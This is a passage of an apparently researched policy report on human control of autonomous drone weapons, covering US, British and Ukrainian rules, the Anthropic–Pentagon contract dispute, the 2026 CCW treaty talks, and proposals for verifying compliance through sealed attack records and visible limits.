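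None of this had become law by early December. LegiScan's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) shows that a July 14 vote to begin considering the Senate's bill failed 50 to 46, short of the 60 votes it needed.

### The HALO Act

Senator Adam Schiff's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (HALO Act), a U.S. Senate bill, copies much of the directive but changes the parts that matter most for upgrades. A semi-autonomous weapon would be exempt from senior review only if it were "without capability" to function as an autonomous one. The exemption would depend on what the drone can do, so its documents would no longer settle the question.

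| Version of the drone | Directive 3000.09 (2023) | HALO Act |
|---|---|---|
| Unarmed | Does not apply | Main rules do not apply |
| Manually aimed, with a laser-guided missile | Does not apply to the missile | Main rules do not apply to the missile |
| Target-suggesting | Applies, but no senior approval | Senior approval if the drone is capable of acting autonomously |
| Self-steering | Applies, but no senior approval | Senior approval if the drone is capable of acting autonomously |
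| Veto | Senior approval twice | Senior approval twice, and no new targets if the link fails |
| Unsupervised | Senior approval twice | Senior approval twice, and no new targets if the link fails |

The most interesting addition is the rule that a drone whose link fails, for example because an enemy jams it, may not select and attack anything an operator had not already selected. Last-stage guidance would remain legal, because the operator chooses the target before the link fails. The rule would stop the veto version from becoming unsupervised in mid-flight, and it would remove much of the reason for building unsupervised drones to get around jamming. A manufacturer might argue that the rule does not apply to a drone with no radio, so the bill would be stronger if it addressed that case.

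The drafting causes other difficulties. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that can select *and* engage targets, but the HALO Act uses "identify, select, *or* engage." An armed drone that only recognizes trucks by itself would therefore be autonomous, and almost every drone with modern software would need senior approval. Schiff may want that. But under the bill, semi-autonomous weapons may also identify and track targets automatically, so the two definitions overlap and would be hard to tell apart. Read literally, one exception for urgent defense covers "unmanned aircraft systems" themselves, though the drafters presumably meant defenses against them.

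The HALO Act would also require a record of what the software and the operator did in each case, detailed enough for someone to check afterward whether they had followed the rules. It allows, but does not require, tests of whether operators have time to reject a recommendation. A requirement would have been better, because approval can easily become a formality. The Senate committee largely followed the Coons-Reed bill instead, so for now the HALO Act is mostly useful for showing that a rule based on capability can be written.

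A bill in the House deals more directly with the quality of approval. Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) reports that it would require "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop" for intentionally lethal uses, and that for five years commanders would have to verify AI-generated targets with a source that does not use AI. The second requirement is better, because an operator who only watches and can veto an attack might satisfy the first. Independent verification would catch many false alerts, but it would not help if the other source were an outdated file, as seems to have happened with the school at Minab.

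### Legal reviews of weapons

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances." Lawyers examine the weapon's normal use rather than a particular attack. They ask whether any treaty bans the weapon, whether it causes unnecessary suffering, and whether its users can direct it at military targets.

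More than 170 states have joined the protocol, including Britain, Russia and Ukraine. Only a small minority are known to review weapons systematically, and the protocol does not require them to publish the results. The United States has not ratified it but reviews its weapons under its own policy. The Department of Defense requires a legal review whenever a service plans to acquire or modify an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon. The legal review should come earlier than the senior approval, when the drone gets software that suggests targets or steers the missile.

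An upgraded weapon can count as new. The International Committee of the Red Cross advises states to review an existing weapon again if they modify it in a way that alters its function, even if it has already passed a review. For drones, the amount of new code is a poor guide to whether the function has changed. Replacing an operator's click with a countdown may take only a few lines, but it lets the software choose the target. Retraining a recognition program can change millions of internal numbers without changing anyone's job.

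Retraining may still matter legally, because it can change the error rate. Even if the error rates stay the same, software that is reliable against an armored column may raise mostly false alerts in a city. A lawyer could reasonably approve the unsupervised drone for attacking the column and reject it for the city. Approval should therefore name the places and targets it covers, and using the drone somewhere else should require another legal review, even if the software is unchanged.

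Checking a new version properly takes a lot of evidence. The unsupervised drone in the earlier example needed a false alarm rate of about 0.025%. To be 95% confident that a new version was at least that good, testers would have to show it about 12,000 harmless objects without a single false alarm. (With no errors in *n* independent trials, the upper limit is roughly 3/*n*, and 3 ÷ 0.00025 = 12,000.) A computer can process 12,000 pictures in minutes, but it is hard to collect that many pictures of harmless things from the part of the front where the drone will fly, after the enemy's latest change of camouflage, and then to do it again for the next version.

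An army at war that updates its software every week will be tempted to treat each update as too small to review, and each one may well be. A sensible rule would compare the new version with the last one that lawyers examined, so that 20 small changes count as one large one. The directive does something like this for autonomous weapons by comparing a modified version with what officials previously approved.

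Software that doesn't fire weapons is harder to classify. Article 36 covers "means or methods of warfare" as well as weapons, and a program that chooses targets for other weapons could plausibly count as one. If governments accepted that reading, lawyers would have to review an unarmed drone once it began ranking trucks as artillery targets, well before the American directive would apply.

### Britain and Ukraine

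Britain, unlike the United States, has no set boundary that an upgrade could cross. The Ministry of Defence requires only "context-appropriate human involvement," and it has declined to adopt an official definition of an autonomous weapon, although a House of Lords committee urged it to in 2023. Ministers have some reason to decline, because the 2017 definition was so demanding that almost no system met it, and a new one could also become outdated.

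Without a definition, though, no particular version of the imaginary drone triggers a decision. The standard has one advantage over the directive: it depends on what people do in a given situation, so a manufacturer can't meet it just by describing a weapon as semi-autonomous. As a party to Additional Protocol I, Britain must also review new weapons, but it keeps the results confidential.

Ukraine's rule appears to be the strictest of the three. People usually describe it as a ban on using AI in the final stage of an attack, but it presumably covers only the decision to attack, so software may steer a drone into a target as long as a person chose the target. A literal ban would outlaw last-stage guidance, which Ukrainian units use routinely.

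If so, the rule applies at much the same point as the American directive, but it bans what the directive only requires approval for. The ban seems to have had some effect, since the drone maker Kokhanovskyy wants it lifted and would have little reason to if it had never hindered him. But his test near Chasiv Yar and the reported trials in Crimea suggest that the ban either has exceptions for testing or is looser than usually described.

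The government's talks with companies about relaxing the rule point to a weakness of any national ban during a war. The country with the strongest reasons to keep people in control of its weapons may also face the heaviest jamming and the worst shortage of soldiers, and its government can change the rule faster than a parliament or treaty conference can. American and British officials currently have less need for unsupervised drones, so they have faced less pressure to relax their rules.

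### Can a supplier set the limit?

On January 9, 2026, Hegseth ordered that suppliers must allow the military "any lawful use" of their AI models. The American AI company Anthropic refused to drop two safeguards from its Pentagon contract, which barred the use of its language model, Claude, in fully autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance inside the United States. Liang describes the Pentagon's response in February and March as "unprecedented coercive actions." On February 27, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth moved to declare the company a risk to the military's supply chain, a label meant for suppliers that an adversary might exploit.

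Anthropic's main argument, made by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was that current AI models were not reliable enough to run autonomous weapons without a person. Amodei accepted that such weapons might one day be necessary for national defense. The company also thought surveillance law had not kept up with what AI could do.

The Pentagon replied that it had no plans for either use, and that a company should not decide which lawful operations the armed forces may carry out. Commanders, unlike Anthropic, answer to elected leaders. A supplier that can withdraw a tool during a war is also a practical danger. CSIS, which is not defending the Pentagon's conduct in this dispute, argues that the government should own the software that coordinates drones so that it doesn't depend on "CEO-level decisions."

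Much of the disagreement is about the word "lawful." No American law forbids autonomous weapons in general, and the directive that restricts them is a policy the Pentagon can rewrite. A promise to use a model only lawfully therefore lets the Pentagon set the limit. The Pentagon could not have changed Anthropic's clause alone, which made the clause valuable to anyone who distrusted the coming revision and was also why the Pentagon objected to it.

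Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a separate designation while it considered the case. Whatever the courts decide about Anthropic, the president has since made the Pentagon's position general policy. Under the White House memorandum of June 5, no company may have the ability to prevent the use of an AI system that troops depend on, or to disable or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. As far as the law permits, agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, though they can grant exceptions of up to a year.

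Crowell & Moring summarizes this as ending contracts with companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. The text is a little narrower, because it requires a repeated pattern of conduct, and a contractual restriction differs from a switch that turns the software off. A cautious supplier would probably not rely on that difference.

The dispute also led to a bill in Congress. *Ranking Members Coons, Reed introduce bill to require human safeguards* (Office of Senator Chris Coons, 2026) presents the Coons-Reed bill as a response to the Pentagon's attempts to blacklist AI companies over their safeguards. Any limit on autonomous weapons would be better set by law than by one company's contract, and both sides of the dispute could accept that in principle.

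Anthropic's clause would have made little difference to the drone over the road, because following a truck doesn't require a large language model. Claude has reportedly been used in headquarters software such as Maven, where a limit on its use could matter more. Even there, the Pentagon can look for another supplier, as it did when Google left Project Maven. The June memorandum makes this easier by telling agencies to buy the most advanced models from several companies at once.

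## Could an international agreement stop such upgrades, and could anyone check?

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. In November 2026, after more than ten years of talks in Geneva, governments again failed to agree to negotiate one. They gave themselves until the end of 2028 to draft a text and will decide later whether to make it legally binding. The current draft would probably cover a drone that picks its own targets, but it no longer includes a clause about reviewing upgrades and has never provided for inspectors. Inspection would be difficult anyway, because a drone that needs an operator's click before it attacks can look identical to one that doesn't.

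### Two more years of drafting

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on weapons including mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so each has a veto in practice.

In 2023 the parties to the convention asked a group of experts for "a set of elements of an instrument," wording that left open whether the instrument would be a treaty. The group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, kept a draft that diplomats call the rolling text, and the group worked on it until September 2026. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) notes that 42 countries had declared the draft a sufficient basis for negotiations a year earlier. By the end of the last session the number had risen to 76, including 70 of the convention's parties, a majority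 (Human Rights Watch, 2026).

The United States and Russia then had much of the draft cut on the final day. The Washington Post reported this, citing documents and three people with knowledge of the talks, and 谭 (2026) summarized the report for China's Xinhua news agency in *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*. The cameras were off and outside observers had left. Each country brought about ten lawyers, and smaller delegations couldn't keep up with the changes. The cuts removed requirements that the weapons work predictably and reliably, that users consider ethics, and that a person review AI-identified targets before an attack. Human Rights Watch says the cuts also removed references to explainability and traceability.

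The cut to human review would probably be the most important one if the clause had imposed a firm duty to review each target, since that would rule out an unsupervised drone. But the *Rolling text* (2025) of the GGE on LAWS, the experts' draft from the previous December, had no rule that strict. It called for "assessment of legal obligations by a human," especially about the effects of selecting and attacking targets, and a commander could arguably make that assessment before launch. Either a later draft was stricter or the press summary overstated the clause.

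The experts' report went to the convention's Seventh Review Conference, held in Geneva from November 16 to 20. Peru's ambassador, Elmer Schialer, had proposed 15 days of negotiations a year in 2027 and 2028, ending in a draft protocol, according to *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026). A group of seven countries wanted 25 days and a draft by the end of 2027.

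A clear majority backed negotiating a protocol by 2028, but the proposal was weakened over the week. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how it changed from a "protocol" to a "framework protocol," back to a "protocol," and then to an instrument with binding and non-binding parts. At about two on Saturday morning, the draft still called for governments to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions." Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and they had been removed by half past three. The parties agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument."

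Jurist reports that the draft final document gives the experts a mandate for 2027 and 2028. At the end of that period, they will recommend whether the result should be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework.

Løvold, who clearly wanted a treaty, calls this a setback, while Switzerland, which presided, called it a "significant step forward." The verb matters less than the dispute over it suggests, since the UN used "elaborate" in 2019 when it set up the committee that wrote its cybercrime convention. But that committee knew it was writing a convention, whereas the Geneva experts don't know whether they are, and any one party can still stop their work from becoming one.

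### What each side wants

Russia told a preparatory meeting in September that existing law fully applies to weapons with AI and that it saw no convincing argument for further bans. The automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, also records Russia's view that these weapons could reduce harm in war. Russia accepts that people must control them but wants each state to choose how. A Russian diplomat was blunter in 2023, saying that human control was the priority for many delegations but that Russia's priorities were "somewhat different" (quoted by Hiebert in *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*).

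**The United States** prefers voluntary norms. It praised the experts' report and asked for more time, more legal detail and voluntary exchanges about each country's practices. In 2025 it had warned against a subjective approach that would vary with each state's policies, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*. Austria replied that human control was not far from existing legal concepts and that new technology justified a new term. The American worry is reasonable because Britain's standard is vague, but the Pentagon's standard is hardly more precise.

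China supported a mandate that everyone could accept and did not press for a treaty. The Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* describes China as consistently arguing in Geneva that such weapons must stay under meaningful human control. But China has in the past defined the weapons it would ban very narrowly. Its 2022 working paper listed features such as being impossible to stop once launched and learning in ways that exceed human expectations. An unsupervised drone that hunted trucks for half an hour and then destroyed itself would have neither feature. India, which also wants talks to continue, warned against stigmatizing new technology and pointed out that countries "inhabit different security realities."

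**The states that want a treaty** include Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama, the seven that led the effort in November. They argue that governments wrote the laws of war without automated targeting in mind. Austria also fears a "myriad of national approaches" and told the September meeting that another round of discussion would settle nothing.

The International Committee of the Red Cross said after the conference that it regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate. It wants binding rules and had told governments in August that the draft was already good enough to start from.

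Much of this depends on whether existing law is specific enough. It already prohibits indiscriminate attacks, as Russia says, but it doesn't specify how large an area a drone may search or whether anyone must see a truck before the drone hits it. A government can therefore add autonomy in small steps and correctly insist each time that existing law still applies. Whether using the weapon complies with that law is a separate question, which often comes up only after an attack.

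### Ban some weapons, restrict the rest

Most supporters of a treaty want it to ban autonomous weapons that nobody could use acceptably and permit the others within limits. Human Rights Watch (2026) praised the experts' draft for this two-part structure.

The first set of rules in the December 2025 draft is quite weak because it bans only what would already be illegal with an ordinary missile. It prohibits using autonomous weapons that are inherently indiscriminate, that cause unnecessary suffering, or whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires. It also prohibits aiming them at civilians.

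The second set is stricter, though it mostly uses the word "should." Armies should limit the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks. They should be able to switch the weapon off in time or have it disable itself, and should use it only against military objects. A commander who followed all this might limit a drone hunting trucks to a few square kilometers of empty road, 20 minutes and a single attack.

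The Red Cross wants a stricter version. Its August working paper (ICRC (2026)) proposes banning autonomous weapons "designed or used to target humans directly" and limiting the rest to targets that are military by nature, such as army trucks. A farmer's truck carrying shells is a lawful target only because of how it is being used, which software would have much more trouble recognizing. The campaign group Article 36 also wants a ban on weapons that target people, but its *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree* describes one as unlikely in the near term.

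Which versions of the imaginary drone the draft would cover depends on how it defines an autonomous weapon. The December text describes one as a combination of weapons and technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator's intervention in those tasks. By September the experts had agreed on a new description, and on the last day their chair, Robert in den Bosch, recorded how the group understood it. According to the United Nations transcript, he explained that the description depends on what a system is capable of, and that the group had declined to refer to the system's purpose. This is nearly the opposite of the American directive, which exempts a drone if its makers *intend* an operator to choose every target.

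The unsupervised drone is clearly covered. Its operator has chosen a category, such as military trucks, but in den Bosch said a weapon still counts if the system itself picks targets within a category.

The **veto** drone looks covered too, because it can attack if the operator does nothing. That partly answers a question the June 2026 draft left open.

The **self-steering** drone is hard to classify. The description excludes attacks in which people have determined the specific target or group of targets, and this drone's operator does that by clicking on a particular truck. But that exclusion depends on how people use the drone, while the rest of the description depends on what the drone can do. The drone is arguably an autonomous weapon if its software already has an unsupervised mode, even if the army keeps that mode switched off and an operator makes every choice. It probably isn't one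 if a programmer would still have to write that mode.

The manually aimed and target-suggesting versions fall outside the description, as does the unarmed one, at least by itself. But an unarmed drone that automatically passes a target's position to a loitering munition might form part of what the December draft calls a "functionally integrated combination." If so, the description would cover some pairs of aircraft even though an inspector looking at either one alone would think it harmless.

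So on paper the description would cover the last upgrade fairly well, but even the unsupervised drone would be legal if its users could keep it within the laws of war.

The draft also no longer has a clause on upgrades. Under the December version, states were to review any modification of an existing autonomous weapon that had "a significant impact" on how it finds, selects and attacks targets. After the September session, France listed legal reviews of modified systems among the missing elements, and the United States said the group needed more time to discuss "when and how" to review modifications. The general duty to review new weapons seems to have survived. It should apply when an army turns a self-steering drone into a veto drone, if the army acknowledges that the result is a new weapon. No specific rule would cover later changes, such as a longer list of targets.

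The clause may come back. *Human Responsibility and Accountability* (Horan, Ellison and Spangenberg, 2026), a report for a Dutch think tank, calls for continuous legal review of materially modified systems. It also finds that the experts' text places few direct obligations on the companies that write the software.

### The same aircraft with different software

Arms inspectors are good at counting objects. Under New START, the last nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia, they could choose a missile and count the warheads on it. To tell bombers from aircraft that resembled them, the SALT II treaty of 1979 relied on "functionally related observable differences," visible features that showed whether an aircraft could do a bomber's job. There may be no such differences between the self-steering drone and the unsupervised one.

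Inspectors could ask to read the software instead. Armies would refuse, because an enemy could learn from the code what the drone recognizes and how to fool it. Turkey, whose industry makes the Kargu-2 and the TB2, stated for the record in September that nothing in the experts' report requires states to share source code or training data. Even if an army did let inspectors read its code, it could load a different version afterward.

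The experts' draft avoids the problem of verification by leaving each state to check itself. The December version calls for domestic legal reviews and "effective internal mechanisms" to investigate incidents, but it provides for no inspectors or outside body to receive complaints.

In *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013), a working paper for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed another approach, which checks the human decision rather than the software. For each attack, the attacking state would keep a secret record of what the operator saw and did, and give a treaty organization a cryptographic hash of it, a short string of characters computed from the file. Any change to the file changes the string, and nobody can reconstruct the file from the string.

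Suppose an operator marks a truck at 14:02 and the drone hits it at 14:03. The control station saves the video and the operator's command, computes their hash and sends it off. Six weeks later, someone alleges that a machine chose the truck. The treaty organization asks for the record, computes the hash again and compares it with the first. If the hashes match, nobody has altered the record since the first hash was computed.

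The amount of data would not be an obstacle. An army using 4.5 million drones a year, roughly what Ukraine planned to buy in 2025, would make about 12,300 attacks a day. At 32 bytes each, a day's hashes would total about 0.4 megabytes, less than one phone photo. The videos would take far more space, but the army would store those itself.

**Cut radio links** need not prevent a check on whether a person chose the target. With the self-steering drone, the operator chooses before the link fails, so the control station already has a record of the choice. That record can't show what happened afterward, such as the drone switching to a similar truck nearby. With the unsupervised drone, the state would have no genuine record to produce, because nobody decided to attack a particular truck.

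A state might fake the video of an operator approving a strike. A matching hash proves that the file hasn't changed since the state sealed it, but not that the file was genuine to begin with. The best protection is to require the hash before the drone hits, because the state would then need convincing video of an attack that hasn't happened yet. If a unit can wait until the evening, it has hours to stage an operator selecting the target in a picture taken before the strike. Units under heavy jamming have the best excuse for sending their hashes late, and they are also the most tempted to use unsupervised drones.

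**Secrecy** is a smaller problem than with software inspections. The hash reveals nothing by itself, but opening a record could show an enemy how good the camera is and where the operator was sitting. An army could limit this by sealing the video, the command and the location separately and opening only the part in dispute. It would still have to trust the organization, probably in the middle of a war.

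This scheme's greatest strength is that changing the software after an inspection hardly matters, because the evidence comes from each attack. Its weakness is that it only detects use. An army could keep 10,000 drones that require a human click to attack, along with an update that removes this requirement, and break no rule about records until it installed the update.

Checking a state's attack records also works only if the state lists every attack. If one listed attack in a hundred had no human decision behind it, investigators who opened 300 records at random would have a 95% chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). But a state that cheats would leave those attacks off its list, so investigators would have to begin with wrecks and craters and ask the state to account for them.

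Ukrainian investigators have already examined drone wreckage from Zaporizhzhia in a similar way. A state's enemies are biased inspectors, but they have access to wrecks and a strong reason to study them. Sealed records would give an accused state a way to answer their claims, which it otherwise lacks.

The records could also indicate how carefully operators checked targets before approving attacks. If they included when a target appeared and when the operator clicked, an investigator could tell a ten-minute check from a two-second one. No government has adopted the scheme. Keeping the reference to traceability that the experts dropped in September would have been a natural first step.

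### Limits that outsiders could see

A treaty could instead restrict something visible. Such limits would be cruder, and how much they hampered an army would depend a good deal on how much jamming it faces.

**A ban on arming certain drones** would be the easiest to check, because missiles and their attachment points are hard to hide on something the size of a Reaper. It would also stop the process before any targeting software had a weapon to control. A defender would lose aircraft that can both watch and strike, but could still use unarmed ones to direct artillery, as armies did for decades. Under jamming the loss might be modest, since large drones also depend on radio links and are easy to shoot down over a well-defended front. But soldiers arm small drones in the field, so inspectors would have nothing to count, and no army that depends on them as heavily as Ukraine's does would give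 them up.

The Missile Technology Control Regime, an arrangement among 35 countries, already restricts drone exports. Its strictest limits cover missiles and drones that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometers, and members are supposed to refuse most sales of these. The Reaper is over the threshold, while Turkey's TB2, which carries about 150 kilograms, is well under it. China is not a member and sold armed drones to Middle Eastern countries that couldn't get American ones. The United States loosened its own interpretation of the rules in 2020 and again in 2025.

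These thresholds measure weight and distance, so they don't distinguish a piloted drone from an autonomous one. Controls on the computers inside would target autonomy more directly, but the Nvidia modules found in Russian drones suggest how easily small commercial parts get past such controls. Export controls do the most harm to a defender that has to import its weapons. If they covered guidance kits, they could leave that defender with drones that jamming can stop, while an attacker with its own factories kept making guided ones.

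**A required communications link** is more interesting, because investigators can look for one in a wreck. The drones at Zaporizhzhia had no antennas. The rule would have to allow fiber-optic cables, which need no antenna, and exempt missiles that fly to fixed coordinates. Finding a link would also show only that an operator could have been in control, not whether one was.

How much a defender would lose under such an agreement depends on what the drone must do when its link fails. If it must break off the attack, last-stage guidance is illegal. At the midpoints of CSIS's hit rates for Ukraine, an army that wants 1,000 hits needs about 1,300 drones with the guidance and 6,700 without it. A defender who is short of drones could hardly accept that. If the drone may finish an attack on a target a person has already chosen, the defender keeps nearly all the benefit and gives up only drones that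 search for targets on their own. That version is much more realistic, but investigators would need something like the sealed records to check it, because the antenna would be the same.

**A ban on targeting people** has the strongest moral appeal, and a defender could still use piloted drones against soldiers and autonomous ones against tanks and radars. The ban would weaken the defender where infantry advances on foot through heavy jamming, though drones controlled by cable could make up for some of the loss. If a list of target types recovered from a drone's software included "person," it might show a violation, but a careful army could encrypt or erase the list.

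A ban on targeting people would also miss some important cases. A drone that targets trucks could still kill their drivers. The software in Zaporizhzhia was reportedly looking for objects such as propane tanks, so the ban would not have applied to it. The Red Cross's other rule, that targets must be military by nature, would have covered that case.

### Agreements outside the Geneva talks

Governments that want a treaty could write one without Russia or the United States. Canada did this with anti-personnel mines after the CCW failed to ban them in 1996, and 122 countries signed a ban in December 1997. Løvold thinks states serious about autonomous weapons will now have to negotiate elsewhere. South Africa, which wants a treaty, warned in September that moving the talks to a forum without the major military powers would deepen the split.

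The mine ban also shows that countries may abandon such promises when war threatens. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland all left it between December 2025 and February 2026 because they feared a Russian attack. They gave six months' public notice, but an army could abandon a limit on autonomy overnight without telling anyone, and a software setting is much harder to recognize than a mine.

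The United States and China, the two largest military powers, may have agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. In November 2026, Voice of America reported US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed to this, but no written statement released after their talks in Shenzhen includes it. By contrast, in November 2024 both governments published the agreement between Presidents Biden and Xi that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

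If Bessent's account is accurate, the understanding could make it easier for the two countries to accept a rule in Geneva. It would not restrict much in the meantime, because "involved" could describe an operator who studies a truck for ten minutes, one who has 20 seconds to object, or a commander who draws a circle on a map and launches the drone.
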